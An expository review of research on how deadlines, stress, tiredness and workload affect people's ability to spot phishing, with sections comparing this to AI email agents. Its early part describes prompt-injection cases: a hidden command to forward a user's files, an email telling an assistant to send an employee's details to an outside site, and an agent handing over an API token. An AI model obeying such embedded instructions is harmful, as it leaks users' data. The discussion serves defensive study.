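# Cognitive load and time pressure in human phishing susceptibility, and what they imply for AI agents

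## Phishing, AI agents and the measurement of susceptibility

Phishing uses a deceptive message, usually an email, to get the recipient to disclose something, open something or take some other harmful action. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as a fraudulent solicitation for data such as bank account numbers, in which the sender "masquerades as a legitimate business or reputable person". *SoK* (Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues, 2022), a review of 45 papers on human susceptibility, includes another aim, which is to get malicious code to run on the victim's machine.

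Most phishing goes out in bulk, with much the same text for everyone. Targeted phishing, or spear-phishing, goes to a chosen person or group, often with details that fit them, and can succeed more often. Both are forms of social engineering, which means attacking a system through the people who use it. NIST's *social engineering* entry first defines the term narrowly, as tricking someone into revealing information such as a password. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (Montañez, Golob and Xu, 2020) uses it for any attack that persuades a victim to act as the attacker intends, including scams and fake social media identities.

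People often read email in a hurry before a meeting or halfway through another task. Time pressure is a limit on the time available to decide. Cognitive load is the demand that current tasks place on a person's limited working memory and attention. Either could plausibly make a reader more susceptible, meaning more likely to fail to recognize a phishing message or to follow its instructions. In the literature up to 2020, Zhuo and colleagues found many experiments on lasting traits such as knowledge, age and personality, but relatively few on the circumstances in which people check email. Software built on language models has now begun to handle email on people's behalf, and attackers can try to deceive it too.

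### Agents that read email

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions, such as sending email, clicking links or running programs. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and writes by repeatedly predicting the next token from the previous ones. Its context is all the text it can draw on at one moment, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, the agent's earlier steps, and any emails or web pages it has retrieved. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and the reasoning budget limits how much of this text they may generate. A crowded context seems roughly comparable to cognitive load in people, and a small reasoning budget to time pressure, but this is only a hypothesis until someone tests it.

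*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested a simple kind of email agent. The agent receives a standing instruction to act as an inbox assistant and one email's sender, subject, body and links. It chooses whether to report, archive, ignore, unsubscribe, reply, follow up, click a link or provide information, then gives its reasons and, where needed, a draft reply. In one test email, a fictional engineer thanks the recipient for some validation results, mentions their Thursday meeting and asks for the current API token, a kind of password that lets one program use another. The engineer claims to need it to configure a data connector before a system changeover. An agent running the model Kimi-K2.5 missed the deception and complied.

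### Deception and prompt injection

That email could fool a busy human colleague in the same way, because it makes a harmful request look routine and contains nothing about AI. In prompt injection, by contrast, text from an outside party enters the model's context disguised as an instruction. For example, a web page might contain a command to ignore the user's request and forward the user's files, in type too small for a person to see.

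An employee knows that a stranger's letter is not an order from the boss, however it is worded, but a language model receives both as one sequence of tokens. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers this the central problem. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system with legitimate powers that an attacker can coerce into misusing them for the attacker's benefit. Developers can train a model to prioritise real instructions, or mark outside text as data, but the underlying technology does not make that distinction itself. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the NCSC's resulting warning that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

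OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes prompt injection as a type of social engineering, and its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than bare commands. Spotting such an attack becomes as hard as spotting a lie, often without the background needed to check it. The Decoder's news article *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison to human fraud misleading. Much of the disagreement goes away when we separate the wording of an attack from the weakness it exploits. The wording may well resemble a con, but the weakness, a missing boundary between instructions and data, has no close human equivalent.

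An email that outside security researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 has features of both phishing and prompt injection. It opens with a friendly follow-up about restructuring documents and lists routine tasks, such as finalising job descriptions and checking budgets with the finance team. Further down, the sender addresses the reader's AI assistant, claims that the assistant has permission to retrieve employee profiles, and tells it to submit an employee's name and address to an outside site, presenting this as a compliance check. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research their emails about a new-employee process.

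The email is a deception because a fraudster might tell a new clerk the same lie about having permission. It is also an injection because the step that sends data out appears only in the lines written for the software. Tan and colleagues exclude explicit attempts to override instructions and fabricated system directives from their attacks, so they would probably exclude this email. This matters for comparisons with people because when an agent fails on a mixed email, either the plausible story or the fabricated directive may have caused the failure, and researchers can test only the story on a human reader.

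### Noticing a deception and acting on it

People may click on an email they suspect in order to find out more, or believe a phishing email but never answer it, so a careful study measures both whether they miss the deception and whether they comply with it. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018) used a 40-item task in which participants indicated how malicious each email seemed and whether they would keep it, trash it or look into it further. The researchers counted both missed phishing emails and misjudged genuine ones.

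Detection and compliance are harder to separate in agents. Tan and colleagues report a rate for each, but they infer both from the agent's output. The detection rate is the share of phishing emails that the agent reports, archives, ignores or unsubscribes from. The compliance rate is the share for which it clicks a link, provides information or drafts an unsafe reply. An agent that archives a fraudulent invoice as ordinary clutter is therefore counted as detecting it. If an agent calls the sender suspicious in its reasoning and then sends a harmless query, that counts as neither detection nor compliance.

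This way of scoring makes sense for safety, since an archived email does no harm whatever the agent's reason for archiving it. It is weaker evidence about why an agent failed, because an agent that never noticed the risk would receive the same score as one that noticed it and went ahead.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Suppose a judge, human or machine, flags suspicious emails in a test that contains both phishing and legitimate ones. Let H be the share of phishing emails flagged and F the share of legitimate emails wrongly flagged. Signal detection theory uses H and F to calculate two separate measures. It assumes that each email seems suspicious to the judge to some degree, and that the degree of suspicion follows one bell curve for phishing emails and another for legitimate ones. Phishing emails seem more suspicious on average, but the curves overlap. The judge flags every email that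 seems more suspicious than some threshold.

Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Response bias is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves:

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. A d′ of zero means the judge cannot tell phishing from legitimate email at all. A judge with a positive c is reluctant to call anything phishing, and one with a negative c is ready to do so.

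A judge might catch 80% of phishing emails and wrongly flag 20% of legitimate ones. If a new condition, such as a deadline, lowers the catch rate to 65%, interpreting the drop requires knowing what share of legitimate emails the judge now wrongly flags.

| Condition | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Fewer catches, same false alarms | 0.65 | 0.20 | 1.23 | 0.23 |
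| Fewer catches, fewer false alarms | 0.65 | 0.10 | 1.67 | 0.45 |

With false alarms unchanged, d′ drops from 1.68 to 1.23 because the judge has become worse at telling the two kinds of email apart. The criterion c also shifts a little, because the midpoint between the curves moves as they get closer together. If false alarms fall to 10% as well, d′ is almost unchanged at 1.67 and only c shifts, because the judge has just become less willing to call an email phishing. The share of phishing emails caught falls by the same 15 points in both cases.

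Better cues or more careful inspection may help a judge who has become worse at telling phishing from legitimate messages (lower sensitivity), while a judge whose threshold has shifted (response bias) may need only a reason to be more cautious. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, concluded that interventions on response bias have a greater net benefit than attempts to raise sensitivity.

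The formulas fail when a judge gets a perfect score, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. This problem arises with short tests and with very capable judges. A common correction takes half an email off a perfect score, so a judge who catches 3 out of 3 phishing emails gets an H of 0.83 (z = 0.97), and a judge who catches 20 out of 20 gets 0.975 (z = 1.96). The length of the test alone therefore changes d′ by about one unit.

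### How researchers test people

The most direct way to measure susceptibility is to show people a series of emails and ask which are fake. Hakim, Ebner and colleagues (2020), in *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)*, asked 97 undergraduates to rate 160 emails each, half of them phishing, on a four-point scale from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious". Some were real emails or real phishing attempts. The researchers wrote the rest, making the safe ones by correcting the grammar and tone of simulated phishing emails. Participants classified 62% of the emails correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The safe email rated most suspicious averaged 3.26, while phishing emails averaged 2.79.

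A sorting task of this kind yields both H and F, with many judgments from each person, and it lets a researcher add a deadline or a second task. In the Phishing Email Suspicion Test, however, each judgment depended partly on the order of presentation, because ratings leaned towards the participant's previous rating and away from the suspiciousness of the previous email.

Email sorting in the laboratory only weakly predicts behaviour outside it. For 84 of the emails, Hakim and colleagues had click records from an earlier field study, whose 158 participants did not know they were being phished. Emails that looked less suspicious in the laboratory had drawn more clicks in the field, but the correlation was only −0.22. This correlation is across emails, and the two studies had different participants. Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older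 age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, tested the same 182 adults in both settings. The participants sorted 40 emails, which gave each person a sensitivity score, and received 60 covert phishing emails at home over 30 days. Those with lower scores were more likely to open the phishing emails, click on them or submit information, with a correlation of −0.21.

Correlations of this size account for only about 5% of the variation. *Replication* (Canfield, Davis and colleagues, 2017) found no relation between performance on a detection task and the malicious software, files and web addresses on participants' own computers, although these can arrive by many routes besides email. A deadline that lowers d′ in a sorting task could therefore have a much smaller or different effect at work.

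Role-played inboxes come closer to ordinary work. Participants take the part of a fictional employee and deal with that person's mail. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025), a study of tools for checking links, gave each participant a typical mix of 11 legitimate emails and 3 phishing ones, with messages from invented co-workers to set the scene. The format can record actions as well as opinions, and it can conceal the purpose of the study. But each person sees few phishing emails, so the results depend heavily on which ones the researchers choose. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), the share of participants who fell for an email ranged from 30% for a request for credit card details to 88% for a message that seemed to come from a known sender. An email that already fools 88% of participants leaves little room for extra workload to raise the rate, even if workload has a large effect on susceptibility.

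Participants in a role-play also have nothing at stake. Zhuo and colleagues point out that they may take more care than usual because they are in a study, or less because mistakes have no consequences. Researchers who recruit online often discard inattentive participants to clean up their data. *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study* (2021), which recruited 600 workers on two online platforms, found that such screening skews the demographic make-up of the sample. In a study of distraction, it may also remove the people most prone to the lapses under study.

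Employers can avoid the artificiality by sending harmless phishing emails to unsuspecting staff. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), employees received three such emails at least two weeks apart, and the company logged clicks, submitted credentials and reports to the security team. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long campaign of more than 13,000 emails that randomly divided staff into 30 groups to reduce the chance of colleagues warning one another.

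These campaigns capture real behaviour under real working conditions, but researchers usually have no record of those conditions at the moment of the click, such as whether the employee was rushing to a meeting. An employee who did not click may have recognised the fraud or never opened the email. Submitted passwords are also hard to interpret. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, the researchers did not store what employees typed, so some of the credentials may have been made up. Because a campaign normally tracks responses to phishing emails only, researchers cannot calculate F, which they need to calculate d′ and c. Reithmaier, Thiel and colleagues add that campaigns reveal little about individual and contextual influences, and that the role-play experiments designed to fill this gap have limits of their own.

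### Warnings and base rates

Most people who sort emails in a laboratory know that they are looking for phishing. *Phishing for the Truth* tested the effect of this knowledge in a role-play in which 117 participants managed 50 emails. The researchers told only half of them that the study was about phishing. The informed group handled phishing emails better and took longer to decide. They improved by telling phishing from legitimate emails more accurately, rather than by becoming more inclined to call any email phishing. *Profiling User Vulnerability to Phishing Through Psychological and Behavioral Factors* (2026), however, describes forewarned participants as generally more suspicious.

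Laboratory values of d′ therefore probably overstate how well people distinguish phishing from legitimate email on an ordinary day. Forewarning may also distort studies of time pressure. Participants who have been warned take extra time to check messages, and a deadline removes that time, so it might hurt their performance more than that of office workers who would not have made those checks anyway.

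Testing with equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails is convenient for measurement, but it makes a judge's flags look more reliable than they would be in ordinary email. Hakim and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1 in 392 emails is phishing. The judge from the earlier example catches 80% of phishing and wrongly flags 20% of legitimate email. In a test where half the emails are phishing, 80% of that judge's flags are correct. In 392 ordinary emails, the same judge would flag about 79, and on average fewer than one of those would be phishing, so about 99% of the flags would be wrong.

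Nobody could work that way, so people reading real email have to set a much higher threshold for calling a message phishing. How much higher depends on how bad they consider each kind of mistake. A judge with the same d′ of 1.68 who considered a missed phishing email and a false alarm equally bad would do best by letting nearly everything through, catching roughly one phishing email in 300. Most organisations regard a miss as far worse than a false alarm and would want a lower threshold than that. A test in which half the emails are phishing doesn't show where their staff actually set it.

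People also seem to miss more malicious emails when such emails are rare. Kaspersky, the antivirus company, describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which 1%, 5% or 20% of a participant's emails were malicious, and participants had more trouble spotting the threats when they were rarer. The sample was only 33 students, but the result agrees with a finding in psychology that people tend to overlook rare targets. Montañez and colleagues also list infrequent attacks among the conditions that raise susceptibility.

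A test of agents, like a test of people, needs legitimate emails, because an agent that archived its entire inbox would achieve perfect detection. Tan and colleagues include benign messages in their synthetic test sets and count wrongly flagged ones against the agent. But about half the messages in those sets are attacks, as in the Phishing Email Suspicion Test taken by students.

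## Time pressure and stress in human judgement of emails

In most tasks, people who answer faster make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. A deadline could worsen someone's judgement of an email in two ways. The reader may settle for less evidence before answering, or the evidence may be poorer, for instance because there is no time to inspect a link. Both lead to more errors, so we can't tell from the number of errors alone which one happened. The drift-diffusion model can help because it accounts for how long people take to answer as well as how often they are right.

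### The drift-diffusion model

The model describes a choice between two answers, here "phishing" and "legitimate". The reader takes in evidence a little at a time, and each piece moves a running total towards one answer or the other. Each answer has a boundary, and the reader gives the answer whose boundary the total reaches first. On average the total drifts towards the correct boundary, at a rate v that represents the quality of the evidence. Random noise also moves the total back and forth, so it sometimes reaches the wrong boundary first.

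The distance between the boundaries, a, represents caution. *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* explains that a harder task lowers v, while an instruction to favour speed or accuracy changes a. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* explains that moving the boundaries closer together produces faster answers and more errors.

If the total starts halfway between the boundaries and the noise has unit size, the chance of a correct answer is

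accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−va))

and the average time taken to reach a boundary is

time = (a/2v) × (1 − e^(−va))/(1 + e^(−va))

The table compares an unhurried reader with two others who make more mistakes. Time is in the model's units, and d′ is calculated as if the reader were equally accurate on phishing and legitimate emails.

| Reader | v | a | Accuracy | d′ | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
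| Unhurried | 1 | 2 | 88% | 2.36 | 0.76 |
| Less cautious | 1 | 1 | 73% | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Poorer evidence | 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 1.23 | 0.92 |

Halving a, the amount of evidence required before a decision, lowers accuracy from 88% to 73% and cuts d′ almost in half, even though the quality of the evidence is unchanged. The criterion c stays at zero throughout. So d′ can fall under a deadline because people stop looking too soon, even if they see the difference between phishing and legitimate email as clearly as before. These people need more time, or a reason to use it, whereas better cues would help people whose evidence is poor.

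A researcher can't tell the last two readers in the table apart by accuracy alone, but one is much faster than the unhurried reader and the other is slower. To estimate v and a, the researcher needs to record both how long each answer took and whether it was correct.

The model fits email only loosely. Researchers typically apply it to very fast choices, as *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* points out, though at least one team has used it for a task that takes several seconds. Evidence about an email also arrives unevenly. Hovering over a link for a second may settle whether the email is genuine, and a reader who skips that step never gets that evidence, so stopping early is often the reason the evidence is poor.

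### Experiments with deadlines

*Email fraud* (Jones, Towse and colleagues, 2019) reports the most straightforward test of time pressure. The researchers showed 36 emails, half of them phishing, to 224 university students and staff aged 18 to 30. Most were real emails the researchers had received. Participants rated each one from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate", with cash prizes for the three most accurate. Some participants, chosen at random, were told they had only five minutes for the whole set, about 8 seconds per email. The rest worked at their own pace and took 10 to 15 minutes, roughly 17 to 25 seconds per email.

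Average d′ was 1.00 with the deadline and 1.19 without it. The gap is about a third of a standard deviation, and the deadline accounted for 3% of the variation between participants (η² = 0.03). The area under the curve also fell, from 0.76 without the deadline to 0.73 with it. This is the chance that a participant finds a randomly chosen phishing email more suspicious than a randomly chosen legitimate one, and it doesn't depend on where people set their threshold.

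Sensitivity therefore fell slightly. The paper doesn't give separate values of c for the two groups, so the threshold may also have shifted. Across both groups, participants missed 33% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 31% of the legitimate ones, which is close to no bias, but the threshold in one group could easily have shifted without changing these totals much. Anyone could check for such a shift in the raw data, which are public.

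Cutting viewing time from 17–25 seconds to 8 lowered d′ by 16%, less than the lost time would suggest. If useful evidence arrived at a steady rate, d′ would grow with the square root of viewing time and would have fallen by about 30 to 40%. People probably get much of what they use from a first impression of the logo, layout and tone, which takes only a few seconds. Consistent with this, most participants accepted well-designed fakes of FedEx, Amazon and PayPal emails and rejected two genuine emails with clumsy formatting.

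Jones and colleagues suggest that a deadline makes people rely on quick intuition instead of slower, deliberate reasoning. In support, participants who did better on a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers also had a higher d′ (a correlation of 0.26). But this correlation compares different people, so it doesn't show how a deadline changes any one person's thinking.

Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, found a somewhat larger effect for online fraud in general. They recruited 170 people in China through the messaging app WeChat and asked them to judge 16 short scenarios, half of them fraudulent. Some of the frauds offered an unexpected gain, and others threatened a loss. The group under time pressure had a limit on each scenario equal to the control group's average time, rounded up (from about 36 seconds to 40 on one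 item).

The paper reports an overall d′ of 1.70 under time pressure and 2.49 without it (η² = 0.045). These figures are probably the sums of the scores for the two types of fraud, because the averages for the two types are only 0.88 and 1.22. If so, d′ fell by about 0.4 for each type. Sensitivity fell either way, and the paper does not report c.

The deadline made a significant difference only for frauds that threatened a loss. Lyu and colleagues suggest that an offer of easy money is an obvious warning sign, which people notice even in a hurry. The diffusion model similarly predicts that a deadline reduces accuracy less when the evidence is strong. Lowering a from 2 to 1 reduces accuracy by about 5 points, from nearly 100% to 95%, when the evidence is strong (v = 3), compared with 15 points when v is 1.

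Several features of this experiment make its numbers less certain. Each type of fraud had only four fraudulent and four legitimate scenarios, so one answer could change a participant's d′ a lot. The researchers needed the control group's times to set the time limits, so they presumably tested that group first and did not assign people to the two groups at random. The paper also describes the rating scale inconsistently, with a high rating meaning "credible" in the instructions and "fake" in the scoring. It doesn't explain how the researchers scored scenarios on which time ran out.

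Deadlines may matter more when the clues are hard to find. Butavicius, Taib and Han (2022), in *Why people keep falling for phishing scams*, studied how time pressure and deception cues affect people's ability to detect phishing emails. In two experiments with 191 participants each, Sturman, Valenzuela and colleagues (2023), in *The role of cue utilization in the detection of phishing emails*, found that sensitivity was higher when there was less time pressure, while response bias depended on how many phishing features an email had. This is the most direct evidence that a deadline mainly affects sensitivity.

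*The Individual Differences in Cue Utilisation, Decision Making, and Time Pressure*, an honours thesis by team member Valenzuela (2021), describes a very similar experiment. Students played the assistant to a fictional professor and sorted 60 emails into ten categories, one of which was phishing. Students who saw each email for 7 seconds caught an average of 2.24 of the 10 phishing emails, while those who saw each for 15 seconds caught 4.34. Time pressure accounted for 14% of the variation, far more than in the other experiments.

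This score counts only the phishing emails caught, so it can't separate sensitivity from response bias. The thesis's sample size and instructions closely match those of one of the two experiments by Sturman and colleagues, so it probably uses the same data and shouldn't count as independent support.

The effect may have been so large because, in about half the phishing emails, the only clue was the link's web address, which students often had to reveal by hovering over a button. Seven seconds is little time to read an email, find the button and check the address. In the model's terms, the deadline probably lowered the quality of the evidence as well as the reader's caution.

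*Behavioural Measures of Phishing Susceptibility* (Rothert, 2023), a master's thesis, however, found that a time limit made no difference to how well people judged emails. It used eye-tracking to record where they looked during the task. An effect as small as the one in *Email fraud* would be easy to miss, since an experiment comparing two groups would need about 300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

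Rothert's eye-tracking data may be more informative than the null result. Under a time limit, participants gave a larger share of their attention to threatening and urgent wording. Attention to that wording was associated with worse judgement, while attention to the sender's details was associated with better judgement. A deadline may therefore change which parts of an email people read, as well as how much they read.

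In *The roles of self-control, need for cognition, impulsivity and viewing time*, Rajagulasingam and Taylor (2021) measured how long 122 students at an Australian university looked at each of 32 emails, up to a limit of 14 seconds. Students who looked for longer were more accurate, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.29 on four measures. They did better on both genuine and phishing emails, which looks more like higher sensitivity than greater suspicion, because suspicion alone would have made them less accurate on genuine emails.

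But everyone had the same limit, so the study can't be used to measure the limit's effect. Students chose how long to look at each email and took about 7 seconds on average, roughly half the time allowed. One averaged 1.6 seconds, barely enough to read a subject line. Students who clicked through for the course credit would have been both fast and inaccurate, which alone could produce the correlation. For the two measures based on intended actions, the researchers also counted "seek more information" as correct for every email, so a student who always chose it would get a perfect score.

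Deadlines can also move the threshold, at least in tasks outside email. In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, 60 people judged whether pairs of photos showed the same person. They had no measurable bias with 8 or 6 seconds per pair, but leaned towards "same person" with 4 or 2 seconds. Sensitivity was worse at 4 seconds than at 6, but did not fall steadily as the limits got shorter. A passport officer with that bias would let more impostors through. Similarly, a hurried email reader would accept more doubtful messages, and researchers who reported only d′ would miss the bias.

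### Deadlines in the laboratory and at work

Participants in these experiments only have to judge emails, and the deadline applies to that task. At work, the deadline is usually for something else, such as a report due at noon, and nobody has asked the employee to check for fraud. Employees can also leave an email until the afternoon or ask a colleague about it, which participants cannot do. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) describes an interview study of time pressure at work, which concluded that its effect on security depends on the workplace, the person and the task. A single laboratory estimate of that effect is unlikely to hold for all of them.

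The comparison group is also unusual, because participants with no deadline have nothing else to do and can study each email for as long as they like. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* lists the absence of time limits in its experiment as one of its limitations, because ample time tends to improve people's decisions. Even on a quiet day, an office worker might read email at a pace closer to that of the hurried group in the laboratory.

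People at work assume that nearly all their email is genuine, and in the diffusion model this assumption moves their starting point closer to the "legitimate" boundary. Suppose that v is 1 and the reader expects 69% of emails to be genuine, for which the best starting point is 0.4 units from the middle. This reader catches 71% of phishing emails when the boundaries are 2 units apart, but only 21% when they are 1 unit apart, because the total then starts so near "legitimate" that a little noise is enough to reach it. False alarms stay at about 4%.

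A reader with no such expectation drops only from 88% to 73%. Experiments in which half the emails are phishing may therefore underestimate the effect of time pressure at work, where people expect far more than 69% of their email to be genuine. But forewarned participants also make extra checks that a deadline can cut out, which would make the experiments overestimate the effect. Without an experiment at work, we can't tell which of these differences is larger.

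Nearly all of this evidence concerns whether people recognise a deception rather than whether they comply with it. Lyu and colleagues mention one exception, a fraud simulation by the researcher Dong Hanchen in which people under time pressure were more willing to transfer money.

### Making people pause

If hurrying causes mistakes, a short delay might prevent some of them. Jones and colleagues think their results give some support to Take Five, a British campaign that encourages people to stop and think before sharing personal or financial details. However, they add that time may be only a small part of the problem.

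In *Experimental Study to Assess the Impact of Timers on User Susceptibility*, Antonucci, Levy and colleagues (2022) tested a compulsory delay. They built a phone app with a simulated inbox, and 106 people used it for a week, receiving five emails a day. When participants in the experimental group opened an email with a link or attachment, they saw a warning with a timer of 3, 5 or 7 seconds, which they could not skip. The researchers also varied the colour of the warning and whether the timer counted up or down.

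Participants clicked on about 88% of the phishing emails when there was no timer, 75% with a five-second countdown, and 88% with a seven-second countdown. If the delay itself helped, seven seconds should have worked at least as well as five. The colour of the warning had a much clearer effect than the length of the delay. When the researchers compared colours, the lowest click rates were about 65%, for grey text with a seven-second timer, and 67%, for red text with a three-second timer. Even so, they recommend a three-second countdown with red text.

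These differences are probably less reliable than the statistics suggest. The analysis treats 1,796 responses to phishing emails as independent, but they came from only 106 people, about 17 responses each, so a few habitual clickers could shift an average. The analysis also leaves out the legitimate emails, so it can't show whether the timer made people better at recognising phishing or just less willing to click on anything.

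People don't necessarily use a delay of this kind to look for evidence. Participants could not interact with the email until the timer ran out, so they could not check where a link led while they waited. In the diffusion model, waiting helps only if the reader keeps accumulating evidence. A better test would show people the sender's address and the link's destination during the same few-second delay, and would also report results for legitimate emails.

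### Stress, arousal and tiredness

Time pressure belongs to the situation, while stress and tiredness are states of the person. They often occur together, but time pressure can occur without stress or tiredness, and vice versa. Experiments on deadlines can fail to separate them. Lyu and colleagues set a time limit slightly longer than the control group's average time, so many people would have had enough time. But the instructions warned that missing answers could affect participants' pay, and the group with the limit scored much higher on a questionnaire about time stress. Worry may have caused some of the harm that Lyu and colleagues attribute to lack of time.

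Evidence about stress on its own is thin, and much of it comes from asking people about their past. *A Moment's Notice* (Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey for AARP, the American organisation for older people, which screened more than 9,000 adults. About 15% had lost money to a scam in the previous year. The researchers then questioned 3,280 people in more detail, including 1,085 who had lost money. The victims reported more stressful life events than the others (an average of 4.0, compared with 1.9) and stronger emotional arousal.

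Stress may have made these people easier to deceive, but there are other explanations. Victims had also encountered 58% more frauds, which gave them more chances to lose money. Financial trouble or illness might cause stress and also bring people into contact with more scams. Losing money to a fraud may also make people search their memory harder for a reason, or remember the period as more stressful.

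A survey can't separate these explanations, but an experiment can if researchers induce the state in randomly chosen participants and then measure how everyone responds to fraud. Kircanski and colleagues did this with emotional arousal in 2018. Even a clear result would leave questions about phishing at work, because arousal can be pleasant or unpleasant and may last only a few minutes, while stress at work can go on for months. Tiredness is close to the opposite of arousal, so it could affect judgement differently.

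Antonucci and colleagues cite research by Hirshleifer and colleagues (2019) on tiredness in financial analysts. The analysts made worse forecasts when they were mentally fatigued, and relied more on rules of thumb as they got more tired. Like employees working through an inbox, they made many decisions in a row. But forecasting doesn't involve deception, and an analyst who makes several forecasts in a day may also have less time for the later ones.

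A well-known case shows how tiredness might matter. Troy Hunt is a security researcher who created Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether their data has leaked. In March 2025 he received an email that appeared to come from Mailchimp, the service that sent his blog's newsletter. According to Information Age's *Have I Been Pwned creator falls victim to scam*, the email claimed that Mailchimp had restricted his account's ability to send email after a spam complaint, and that he needed to review the account.

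In *A Sneaky Phish Just Grabbed my Mailchimp Mailing List*, Hunt describes being "really jet lagged and really tired" in London. Hunt followed the link in a phishing email to a fake site and entered a username, a password and the one-time code meant to protect the account. The page hung, and Hunt realised moments later what had happened, but the attackers had already exported the mailing list. *Troy Hunt's Mailchimp List Data Breach*, from Have I Been Pwned, reports that the list held about 16,000 email addresses. Willison (2025) notes that some belonged to people who had already unsubscribed.

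Hunt had the relevant knowledge, and there was a clue on the screen. The password manager, a program that stores passwords and fills them in, had left the login form empty. Such programs normally fill in details only on the site for which the user saved them, so the empty form suggested that this was a different site. Hunt typed the details in by hand. In terms of the diffusion model, Hunt either did not take in this useful evidence or had already decided.

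Hunt had caught many similar emails before and called tiredness "a major factor" in falling for this one. The explanation is plausible and comes from someone who knows the subject well, but Hunt gave it after the event. The email was convincing and its claim was alarming, so Hunt might have believed it even when rested. To judge the effect of tiredness, we would also need to know how many of the earlier phishing emails Hunt caught while just as tired, which nobody records.

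## Workload, divided attention and forgotten security goals

Hunt was tired, but many people who answer a phishing email are awake and busy with something else. They may be trying to remember figures for a report or clear forty messages before a meeting.

People use working memory to hold information in mind and work with it, for example when they read a phone number and then dial it. It has room for only a few items, and Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, explain that keeping them there takes continued rehearsal or attention. Long-term memory for facts and events doesn't require this effort. An employee may know that a real bank writes from its own domain, but recalling that fact and comparing it with the address on the screen takes working memory. Any other task that uses working memory at the same time adds to the employee's cognitive load.

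Cognitive load often comes with time pressure, but someone can hold eight digits in mind and still have all afternoon to read an email. The source of the load also matters. *The Impact of Workload on Phishing Susceptibility* (Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues, 2024) cites a simulated phishing study in which a higher load from checking whether emails were legitimate was associated with lower susceptibility. A questionnaire that measured only how hard people were thinking would group these careful checkers with distracted readers.

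### How load could cause mistakes

Load may leave people too little capacity to inspect an email properly. Jenkins and colleagues describe two models of how tasks interfere with each other. In one, tasks share a fixed pool of mental capacity, so each gets less. In the other, some mental operations can serve only one task at a time, so the other task is delayed or done less well. On either model, a reminder to watch for phishing frees no capacity, so it should do little unless readers take effort away from their other task, which should then get worse.

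Load may also narrow attention to whatever the main task requires. A clerk who opens an email to find a delivery date may find it and move on without looking at the sender's address, even with mental capacity to spare. Zhuo and colleagues point out that people normally read email for its content and question its legitimacy only when something looks wrong. If narrow attention is the problem, a reminder that points to what people overlook, such as one that highlights the sender's address, should work better than a general warning to be careful.

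Another possible explanation is that people forget they meant to check for phishing. According to the memory-for-goals theory, a goal fades from memory unless something renews it, and people act on whichever goal is most active. A demanding task keeps its own goal active while the goal of checking for phishing fades. If this explanation is right, a brief, general reminder should restore much of the lost accuracy, even if it contains no new information, and should help most when load is high.

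However, a successful reminder would not prove that people had forgotten the security goal. They may remember it but set it aside because checking slows them down. *The impact of attention and task performance on antiphishing performance* treats avoiding phishing and staying productive as goals that can conflict in daily work. A reminder could still help these people by making the risk seem more important.

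### Remembering digits while judging emails

*Phishing detection in multitasking contexts* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experimental test of these ideas, two online experiments based on the memory-for-goals theory. The experiments had 977 participants in total, according to *Phishing emails and multitasking don't mix, new study shows*, a news article from Jiang's university, Binghamton University. Participants' primary task was to memorise numbers or work-related details, and their secondary task was to spot phishing messages. They memorised eight digits under high load and two under low load, according to a secondhand summary, LeadingAge Ohio's *If you check your email while busy, you are most likely to*.

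Participants with more to remember were less accurate. The Binghamton article and Parker (2025), in *Multitasking Raises Risk of Phishing, UAlbany Study Finds*, both say accuracy "plummeted", which is probably too strong, and neither gives a figure. mr-branding's *Under Pressure, Even Trained Users Miss the Signs of Phishing* (2025), another secondhand summary, gives a p-value of 0.049 for the first experiment, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. If that figure is right, and about half the participants took part in that experiment in two equal groups, the loss was about 0.18 standard deviations, roughly half the effect of the five-minute deadline in *Email fraud*.

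The researchers also tested a reminder, which Parker gives as "Be cautious, some messages may be phishing attempts". It made people more accurate overall and reduced, but did not eliminate, the harm done by load. This is what we would expect if load made people forget to look for phishing, since the reminder contained no advice on how to recognise it and the participants already had the task of looking for it. In *Why our brains miss red flags about phishing* (Lawson, 2025), co-author Milena Head explains that such cues work by reactivating the goal of detection rather than by adding information.

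The result has at least two other possible explanations. One is that participants who saw the reminder may have put less effort into memorising and more into the emails. Their memory scores could show this, because they should then have recalled fewer digits. If the reminder only brought back a forgotten security goal, recall should have dropped slightly, because participants spent longer on each email, or not at all.

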